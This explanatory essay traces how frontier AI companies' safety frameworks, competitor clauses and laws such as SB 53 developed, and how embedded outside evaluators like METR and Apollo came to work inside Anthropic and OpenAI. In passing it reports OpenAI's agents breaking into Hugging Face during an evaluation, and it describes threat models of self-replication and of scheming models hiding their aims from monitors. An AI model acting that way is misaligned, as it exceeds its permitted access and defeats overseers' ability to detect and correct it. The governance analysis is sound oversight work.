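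Anthropic first used these safeguards in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold. Eight days earlier, it had narrowed the security standard so that it no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The company argued that misuse of a weapons-capable model was more likely to come from users defeating its filters than from theft by one of a few employees. The argument may well be right, but the change shows that a company that writes its own framework can alter what a safeguard requires just before it has to meet the requirement.

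OpenAI and Google DeepMind place the decision at a similar level, and neither gives an outsider a veto. At OpenAI, an internal safety group makes recommendations, and the chief executive or a designee decides whether to release the model and whether to accept any remaining risk. Google DeepMind releases a model that has reached a threshold only after an internal body approves a *safety case*, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable.

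Most thresholds are written in words, but some of xAI's are numbers. It will deploy a system if the system answers fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry and is dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. These rules are easier to check than a phrase like "significantly help", though the second sets a very low standard for honesty.

METR found safeguards on deployment and some form of accountability in all twelve policies. Nine had conditions for halting deployment, and eight for halting development. The count of eight is generous because it includes NVIDIA, whose quoted text mentions only mechanisms to pause development "when necessary". So at least a third of the companies with a framework had not said when they would halt development.

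### From three companies to twelve

OpenAI published a first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. A few days later, at the summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) notes that only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already released detailed policies.

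In the Seoul text, each company agreed to assess the risks of its models, set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless it reduced them, and explain how it planned to stay below those thresholds. If no safeguard could keep the risk low enough, it would not develop or deploy the model. The companies agreed to publish their frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They would take advice on the thresholds, including from their home governments as appropriate, but each company would set its own. The commitments were voluntary and included no penalty for breaking them.

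Four more companies signed later, and by December 2025 twelve of the twenty had published a framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework was for AI that runs on its devices. (Auditors have separately scored how well the published frameworks meet the commitments.)

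The Seoul deadline clearly got companies to publish. Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft and xAI all published a framework or a draft in February 2025, the month of the Paris summit, and it is very unlikely that all six finished independently at that moment. The timing doesn't show that the promise changed how any of them built models.

Outsiders also made frameworks easier to write. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a template that smaller developers can adapt, with placeholders for the details. The Frontier Model Forum's *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* advises firms to describe, as far as they safely can, the safeguards they plan to apply at each threshold.

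### How one phrase spread

Among the clauses in METR's comparison, the phrase "autonomous replication and adaptation" is one of the easiest to trace to an outside draft.

In 2023, a model's ability to copy itself onto other computers and keep itself running had several names. Shevlane and colleagues called it "self-proliferation". The White House used "self-replication" when it announced a set of company promises. ARC Evals used "autonomous replication and adaptation", or ARA, for the ability to acquire resources, make copies and cope with new obstacles. In its September 2023 proposal, ARC Evals suggested that a developer regularly test for ARA and, if the ability appeared before security was good enough, take decisive action, such as confining the model to an extremely secure setting or pausing development.

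Anthropic adopted autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) as a threshold in its first policy, as did Magic, a company that builds AI for programming. In METR's 2025 edition, Magic's policy lists ARA as a threat, alongside cyberattacks, automated AI research and possibly biological weapons. Magic commits to developing detailed tests for these threats before it deploys frontier coding models. It also describes pausing development as a last resort if a model passes a "red line".

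Magic may have taken the phrase from Anthropic's policy rather than directly from ARC Evals. Either way, the same three terms and abbreviation are hard to explain without ARC Evals, especially since other names were available.

In October 2024 Anthropic replaced the ARA threshold with a "checkpoint", which would lead to more testing and faster preparation but no longer automatically trigger stronger safeguards. Anthropic explains in its changelog that it had wanted some threshold while it worked out which threats mattered, and that it no longer thought these abilities required ASL-3. By December 2025 METR listed autonomous replication among the threats that only some policies cover. ARC Evals had influenced the wording of Anthropic's policy, but a year of experience changed the company's view of what the policy should require.

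### What became law

In September 2024 California governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to write and follow safety protocols. He then asked a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes to advise the state. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (June 2025) recommended more transparency about safety practices, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting incidents. State senator Scott Wiener expanded another bill, SB 53, to reflect that advice, and Newsom signed it in September 2025.

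SB 53 requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework, in the wording quoted by METR. The framework must describe how the company approaches thresholds, safeguards, the security of model weights and the use of third parties to assess risk. It must also describe how the company reviews its assessments before deploying a model or using it extensively internally.

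The duty to comply lets the state enforce what would otherwise be a promise. But the duty to *describe an approach* lets the company decide most of what it is promising. A developer that set a very high threshold, published it and stuck to it could satisfy this part of the law. Where METR compares the conditions for halting development, it quotes a rule from the EU Code but none from SB 53.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, also requires large developers to publish their safety protocols, and it requires them to report serious incidents to the state. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026) gives 1 January 2027 as the act's starting date.

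The European Union's AI Act legally obliges providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. Its signatories agree to continue developing, selling or using a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. If the risks are not acceptable, they must first reduce them to an acceptable level. Companies define their own risk tiers, but the tiers must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not reached.

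| Rule | What binds a developer | What the developer still decides |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (since January 2026) | Publish a framework on the listed subjects and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation | Where thresholds lie, which safeguards are enough and whether to include a pause |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Publish safety protocols and report serious incidents | Much of the content of the protocols |
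| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce systemic risks, under the Commission's supervision | How to do so, and whether to sign the Code |
| EU Code of Practice (signatories only) | Proceed only when systemic risks are acceptable | The risk tiers and, in the first instance, whether a risk is acceptable |

*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, identifies four duties that the rules share: writing a safety framework, publishing it, assessing risks and mitigating them. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, company frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. That is plausible for the two state laws and for the Code, which came after several companies had published frameworks. It is less convincing for the AI Act itself, because negotiators reached political agreement on it in early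 December 2023, before OpenAI or Google DeepMind had published a framework.

By 2025 ideas were also moving from regulators back to companies. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), another template for developers, draws mainly on the EU Code and less on existing company policies. If a future company framework resembles METR's template, the ideas they share may have originally come from a regulator.

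These laws don't necessarily make a company's best-known policy binding. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and handles the requirements of laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance documents. SB 53 also lets a developer change its statutory framework, even to weaken it, as long as it publishes any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days.

### Anthropic drops its pause pledge

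In 2023 Anthropic wrote that its system of safety levels would implicitly require it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with its own safety procedures. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the sentence. GovAI summarises the commitment more firmly, saying Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

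The pledge was always partly conditional. From October 2024, a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent protections. If it did so, the company would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

Anthropic had loosened other rules before 2026. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had completed one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It extended the testing interval to six months, arguing that three months led to rushed work. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before its models reached the level below.

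Version 3.0, effective from 24 February 2026, went much further by separating what Anthropic would do regardless of other companies from what it recommended for the whole industry. For AI that could dramatically speed up AI research, for example, it recommends that any developer make a strong argument that even users backed by leading states couldn't cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing its weights. Anthropic's own plan is to complete ambitious security research projects, log all critical development work, systematically examine its models' behaviour and publish the findings. These steps would be useful, but Anthropic could complete them all and still be unable to make the argument it recommends.

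The new policy retains a promise to delay in two situations and a weaker promise in a third. The first two situations involve "highly capable" models, which for now means models that could produce two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, in one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | Delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
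| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument | Match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay until it can |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The list omits the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and at least one has weak safeguards or reveals too little for anyone to tell. Anthropic has not committed to delaying in that case, although it may choose to.

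Anthropic promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, assessing the overall danger from its models. If it goes ahead with a model partly because rivals pose similar risks anyway, the report must compare their safeguards with Anthropic's and describe what Anthropic did to encourage regulation. If that argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of safety goals. It will grade itself against these goals but does not consider them "hard commitments".

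### Reasons and objections

Anthropic (2026) presented the rewrite as a response to more than two years of experience with the policy's benefits and shortcomings. The main reason given in the policy was a collective action problem. Anthropic argued that the danger to society depends on what every developer does, so if a careful company paused while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It also found lists of required controls too rigid for future models whose abilities it could not predict.

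Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* cites an executive who told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". The chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulators.

That argument is reasonable, but it doesn't explain the timing. Anthropic already had competitors in 2023, and ARC Evals discussed the same problem in its proposal that year. One change since then was that the models had come closer to the thresholds. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic reported that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, though it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not. Crossing this threshold would not by itself have forced a pause, and the sequence doesn't prove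 a motive, but the old policy was probably about to become harder to keep.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believed it had broken its commitments. Some concluded that safety commitments from any AI company were worthless. Others asked why another developer should make a promise that Anthropic, with its reputation for caution, could not keep.

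Whether Anthropic broke a promise is unclear, because Anthropic (2023) called the first version of its policy "a public commitment to a concrete framework" but wrote in the same sentence that it would evolve. The company announced the change and published the new text, so it did not secretly violate the old policy. However, people had relied on the pledge because it was supposed to hold even when pausing became costly. A pledge that the company can remove before then gives outsiders little assurance, even if every amendment follows the rules.

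Anthropic's policy is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, in which the company agreed not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below its thresholds. The policy lets it proceed despite a high absolute risk because others are taking similar risks. Anthropic could reply that the Seoul text lets each company define which risks are intolerable. That may be correct, but it would also mean that the Seoul promise was weaker than it sounded.

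ARC Evals had itself suggested an exception in 2023, under which a developer might continue if rivals posed an unacceptable risk and the developer had exhausted other ways of preventing it, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The developer would have to tell its employees, board and state authorities that it was using the exception and that its work was no longer safe. Version 3.0 includes some of this, such as duties to acknowledge significant risks and to report on advocacy. The main difference is that ARC Evals would have had a company pause unless it could justify continuing, whereas version 3.0 requires Anthropic to delay only in specific circumstances.

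Anthropic has since amended the policy several times. Version 3.1, in April 2026, clarified that Anthropic remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Later that month, version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside review of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3, in May, revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's notes on these versions do not mention restoring the old pledge. METR's *Published company policies* also lists a version 3.4.

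### Competitor clauses in other frameworks

OpenAI made its safeguards depend on its rivals before Anthropic did. When it revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. GovAI examined this kind of provision in an October 2025 paper, *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, four months before Anthropic's rewrite.

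The comparison with rivals is less obvious in some other policies. Google DeepMind may consider its security adequate if, for example, it matches or exceeds that of other models with similar capabilities. A company could meet that test with poor security if the whole industry's security is poor. Meta stops development at its highest threshold only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario and the company can't reduce the risk. Once a rival's model enables the same scenario, Meta could argue that its own is no longer unique.

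Some safety frameworks measure a model's danger against a fixed baseline, so a competitor's dangerous release doesn't make the next model look safer. OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical weapons measures how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind compares expected harm with a world without generative AI. A framework can therefore define danger strictly but be flexible about how much protection that danger requires.

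Competitor clauses have a real justification, because withholding a model may prevent little harm if another model already makes the same dangerous knowledge available. But each company judges its rivals' safeguards from incomplete information and has a commercial reason to judge them harshly. If several companies have such clauses, one company's lapse could also allow all the others to relax their own safeguards.

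### How much the outsiders influenced

People at research institutes clearly influenced the form and vocabulary of safety frameworks. Anthropic credited ARC Evals, and an unusual phrase from ARC Evals appeared in two companies' policies. Together, these facts make a coincidence very unlikely. The acknowledgement alone would be weaker evidence, since thanking a respected non-profit also benefits the company's reputation.

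It is much less certain whether Anthropic would have adopted a similar policy without ARC Evals. One of Anthropic's co-founders had already signed the May 2023 paper. Governments were also interested. The White House had obtained safety promises from companies that summer, and ARC Evals cited a speech by the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, that discussed responsible scaling. Anthropic may have wanted a policy anyway and used ARC Evals to improve it. The published documents also don't show whether the pause pledge came from the non-profit, the company, or people with roles in both.

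Whether a company's staff co-wrote the May 2023 paper doesn't explain much about how quickly it published a safety framework. Google DeepMind had ten authors on the paper and took a year to publish one. OpenAI had two and took seven months, while Anthropic had one and took four. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had none, and they published at the Seoul deadline. The government-backed promise probably influenced those three more than the paper did, though the paper and the first three frameworks may have shaped what governments asked for.

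The less demanding parts of the idea spread most widely. Every company in METR's comparison described some safeguards, and California legislators made publishing a framework compulsory. Fewer companies wrote down when they would stop development, and Anthropic later made its own promise much narrower. Companies may have resisted the more demanding parts, or lawmakers may have preferred to start with rules that companies had already shown they could follow. The second explanation would fit ARC Evals' plan for voluntary policies to serve as practice for regulation. It would also mean that companies helped shape their own regulation by choosing what to practise.

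## Case history: outside evaluators inside the companies

In 2020 Brundage and colleagues put third-party auditing first among their ten recommendations, but asked only for a task force to study it. By November 2026 six METR employees had desks at Anthropic, and OpenAI had signed agreements with four outside organisations. Most of this change happened within about a year, and it began before the auditing report of January 2026 described the idea most fully.

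### What the auditing report asked for

Brundage and colleagues defined a frontier AI audit as a rigorous third-party check on a developer's safety and security claims, based on deep and secure access to information the company doesn't publish. Auditors would also compare the company's practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI.

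The report's AI Assurance Levels run from AAL-1, where auditors mostly take the company's word, to AAL-4, where they hardly need to rely on it. Suppose a company claims its monitoring software catches AI agents that try to escape from a test. At AAL-1, an auditor might read the company's results. At AAL-2, she might attack the software and interview the engineers who handle its alerts. At AAL-4, she would also need proof that the company uses the version she tested.

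Auditors need more access at higher levels. This can include a model's internal workings, the training process, how the company divides its computing power, records of decisions, and interviews with staff. A few auditors might read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. Boards, and sometimes regulators, would get the full report, and the public would get a redacted one. Conclusions would lapse once the assumptions behind them no longer held, because an AI system can change within days.

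### METR's reviews before the pledges

Companies had given outsiders limited access for years. Since GPT-4 in 2023, OpenAI has let outside groups test early versions of its models before release. These tests show what a model can do but reveal little about how the company uses the model internally or whether anyone there would notice it misbehaving.

METR began a broader kind of review in October 2025, when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models would sabotage human efforts on their own initiative. Anthropic shared both the full draft and the public version, METR asked for more evidence, and both organisations revised their texts (METR, 2025). But METR had to assume that Anthropic was answering many questions in good faith, and it did not think its methods would withstand a developer that tried to game the review. These limits put the review close to AAL-1.

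In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 and told readers about the redactions in the public version. According to METR's *Updates*, a METR employee also spent three weeks that month attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In May, METR (2026) reviewed what Anthropic had written about the risks of automated AI research and expected the company to change its public text.

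METR then tried the method on several companies at once. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published on 19 May, each company provided its most capable internal model, the model's raw chains of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it answers), and confidential information about how the company used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company, then wrote the public report after the companies had approved what it could disclose. This gave the companies a large say in which evidence the public saw. METR planned to repeat the exercise at intervals instead of waiting for product launches. Regular evaluations suit the risk better because a company may use a model internally for months before selling it.

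In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examine its internal records of the incident, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). METR's *Brief independent investigation* (August 2026) found that about 700 agents had joined the attack.

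### The September pledges

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. As a first step he committed Anthropic to bringing in embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise the same day. KJZZ describes Altman's pledge as a promise to follow Anthropic in giving evaluators more access, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes it as a much more demanding promise to match Anthropic's employee-level access.

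Six days later more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed an open letter on how the companies should carry out such promises. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets five conditions:

1. Evaluators are independent and keep editorial control. No frontier developer owns or governs them, does other significant business with them, or makes their pay depend on what they find.
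2. Each company brings in several organisations with different expertise, and they can tell the public where they disagree with each other or with company staff.
3. Evaluators publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak directly to the board. The company can redact only to protect critical interests such as security and privacy, and it must do so within a time limit.
4. Companies do not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and evaluators have funding that would survive such a conclusion.
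5. Evaluators get the same access as highly privileged employees, including candid one-to-one conversations with staff. Sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties is exempt.

At least nine of the signatories had co-written the January report, including Brundage and Anderljung. Several others worked for organisations that evaluate models, such as METR, Transluce and SecureBio, so they were helping to set the terms of their own future work. But some of those terms would cost them money. For example, the first condition would bar evaluators from taking other significant business from the developers they evaluate.

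Apollo Research excludes anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluating that company, and it refuses work that would misrepresent its results. It also proposed that third parties assess a model's training run as well as the finished model, because a model that was "scheming", or hiding its real aims from its developers, might behave well in its final tests. The third parties would examine intermediate versions of the model, the signals that rewarded it, and what the developer did when it saw warning signs.

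On 29 September Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists the signatories. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) summarises the relevant part as a pledge to partner with "independent external auditors or evaluators". That pledge is easier to meet than Amodei's promise, because an evaluator can be independent and external without having an employee's access. The accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (September 2026).

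### Accenture as an evaluator

By 18 September, the day the Forum published its letter, Anthropic had chosen its first partner under the pledge. Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, would evaluate its models and test their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years.

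Accenture doesn't meet the Forum's first condition because it does other significant business with Anthropic. The two companies announced a partnership in December 2025 under which Accenture planned to train about 30,000 staff to use Claude so they could help clients adopt it. The billion-dollar investment doesn't necessarily break the separate rule on payment, which forbids only rewards that depend on the findings.

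Anthropic's own test instead requires that evaluators hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture might pass, since a firm of its size could probably survive losing Anthropic as a partner. The Forum's test is better here because a consultancy that sells services built on Claude loses business if its clients distrust Claude, whether or not it could survive the loss.

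There are still reasons to involve a firm like Accenture. It can hire at a scale that non-profits can't, and Brundage and colleagues wanted for-profit auditors in the field and wanted their number to grow quickly. Anthropic also admitted that there was no settled way to fund independent evaluation and no standard for what evaluators should see. But Reuters reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* that Anthropic's arrangements with other evaluators were still at an early stage in mid-October, with narrower access and weaker rights to publish. Until Faculty can publish findings that Anthropic dislikes, its work will do little to reassure outsiders.

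### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, where Korbak was METR's main technical contact.

Both men link their dismissals to outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He took this as an accusation that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that it dismissed him for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability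 to monitor what its agents think. Wang, by contrast, wrote that OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed that access for work and couldn't get the IT department to remove it.

OpenAI denies that it fired anyone for raising safety concerns. Its research leaders wrote in a statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. They also described a breach of trust beyond what the three researchers had discussed in public. OpenAI told NPR, whose report KJZZ carried, that each had broken policies more than once and that the violations were not limited to work with an outside evaluator. METR declined to comment.

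Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because OpenAI has not published the details of the alleged violations. Both may be partly true, since Korbak's job was to give confidential information to an outside organisation, and he and OpenAI could honestly disagree about what he was allowed to share.

The three researchers feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. It had not done so by mid-November. On 22 October METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood attacked OpenAI's internal monitoring system, and in November OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR. The researchers' other warning, that colleagues were now afraid to speak, is harder to check and may matter more, because evaluators depend on employees to tell them where to look. The Forum's fourth condition protects evaluators from retaliation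 but not the employees who talk to them.

### Anthropic's terms with METR

Reuters reported in mid-October that both companies initially wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish because they worried about trade secrets. On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic announced its terms the next day. One of Reuters' sources said the company had recently become more open in the talks.

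Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space, and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto what they publish about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories that it and METR agreed in advance, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted material.

METR doesn't see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for its competitors, although it tries to share details when they are important to an assessment. For the same reason, METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work. The worry about leaks is reasonable, since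 METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public AI models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had obtained nothing sensitive. The Forum's letter would let Anthropic withhold customer data but has no similar exception for model architecture.

Anthropic is developing three tiers of outside evaluators, and METR is at the highest. Evaluators at the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, started there with the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators at the middle tier see more and can publish without permission, subject to redactions they can dispute. When a company advertises its "independent evaluators", it could therefore mean people who need its approval to publish, so readers need to know which tier the evaluators are in.

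Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators placing examiners inside large banks, but concedes that the parallel is imperfect. For one thing, a bank can't choose its examiners.

### What METR found at Anthropic

The first detailed results came on 5 November, from a project described in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that the project was separate from the September pledge and began well before it. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They conducted about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on unreleased models, staffing, computing power and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

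METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that using AI in research accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that, in informal polls, employees estimated the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated those answers as very weak evidence, partly because a faster employee doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

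These findings are more precise than anything outsiders could have worked out from released models, but the public can't check most of them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and lists the important evidence they could and could not discuss. McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, but he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

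METR had also read the private version of Anthropic's August risk report. In the published version, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where its central estimate was just below two and it considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

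The wording mattered because Anthropic had set itself an early warning threshold for automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further. After reading her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy, she thought Anthropic seemed to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration", according to Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis, including where it stood against its Responsible Scaling Policy.

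Without access, METR could not have known that the private report was less confident than the public one. This is the clearest benefit of the arrangement so far. The comparison's publication is also some evidence of METR's independence, since Anthropic had little reason to want it published while preparing to sell shares to the public.

### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. It called them the first phase of its embedded assessments and presented them as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord. Assessors would receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needed. These could include unreleased models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with staff.

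A team of six from Apollo will spend four months inside OpenAI investigating whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. The team will test four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that it would be visible in their reasoning. OpenAI agreed to provide training checkpoints, training data and records of how it intervened during training, which is close to what Apollo had proposed for its training-run assessments.

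METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities, but only within that run and the agreed access. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will mainly serve OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to improve safety. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and Goodfire had turned the idea down.

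Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements and thinks OpenAI chose credible partners, but he objects that the agreements don't provide the employee-level access he understands Altman to have promised. He notes that OpenAI cited the accord without mentioning Altman's pledge, and he suspects the company is retreating to the weaker promise, though he hopes the pilot will lead to more. He reports that former OpenAI safety researchers called the conditions unacceptable.

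He is right about access, because an employee who finds something odd in one training run can usually ask about the next, whereas METR would have to negotiate. OpenAI could reply that this is a first phase and that it never gave a date for later ones. Its programme has at least as many staff as Anthropic's, since Apollo's team alone is as large as METR's team at Anthropic.

The table compares the Forum's conditions with what Anthropic promised in September and October and with the terms each company agreed.

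| | Forum's conditions | Anthropic's promise | Anthropic's terms with METR | OpenAI's agreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Same as highly privileged employees, except for third parties' sensitive data | Comparable to an employee's | Similar to internal risk teams, without customer data, privileged material or model architecture | Some of researchers' resources, chosen for each assessment |
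| Payment | None that depends on findings | Evaluators not financially dependent on the company | None, but METR accepts free use of models | None to METR |
| Commercial independence | No ownership, control or other significant business | No equity or operational dependence | METR relies on donations | Apollo excludes staff with a financial interest; OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire |
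| Right to publish | Findings and evidence | Freedom to publish | No company veto | Apollo will publish two reports, with limits on what it learns from staff |
| Power to redact | Only to protect critical interests, within a time limit | Some information stays private | Narrow categories agreed in advance; METR can object publicly | Confidential information, including evidence behind conclusions; Apollo can explain the effect |

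The most worrying of OpenAI's terms are the limits on how Apollo can use conversations with staff. If an employee tells Apollo about a problem, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal. The rule may prevent Apollo from publishing gossip, but so soon after the dismissals, employees may be reluctant to tell Apollo anything that OpenAI would then be asked to confirm.

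### Money and staff

METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, though companies have given it access and free use of their models. It relies on donations but refuses them from employees of frontier developers. In 2024 it received about $17 million through a philanthropic initiative (*New Support Through The Audacious Project*, 2024). By August 2026 it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. Accenture's planned investment is about fourteen times that sum.

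METR is funded by donations, so it avoids the worst problem of commercial auditing, in which the company being examined pays the examiner. But it still depends on companies for access. A company that disliked a report could decline to renew the arrangement, and METR would lose the information it needs for its work.

The teams are also small. METR's study of acceleration at Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He argued that large banks get teams of resident examiners, and that METR's staff would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. The teams' size is a good reason not to treat their silence about a subject as reassurance,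 but it doesn't weaken their findings on questions they had time to study, such as the speed of Anthropic's research.

### Audit laws

Experts told Reuters they were concerned about the evaluators' independence because Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them. Only a law could take that choice away from the companies. California's SB 53, already in force, requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess risk.

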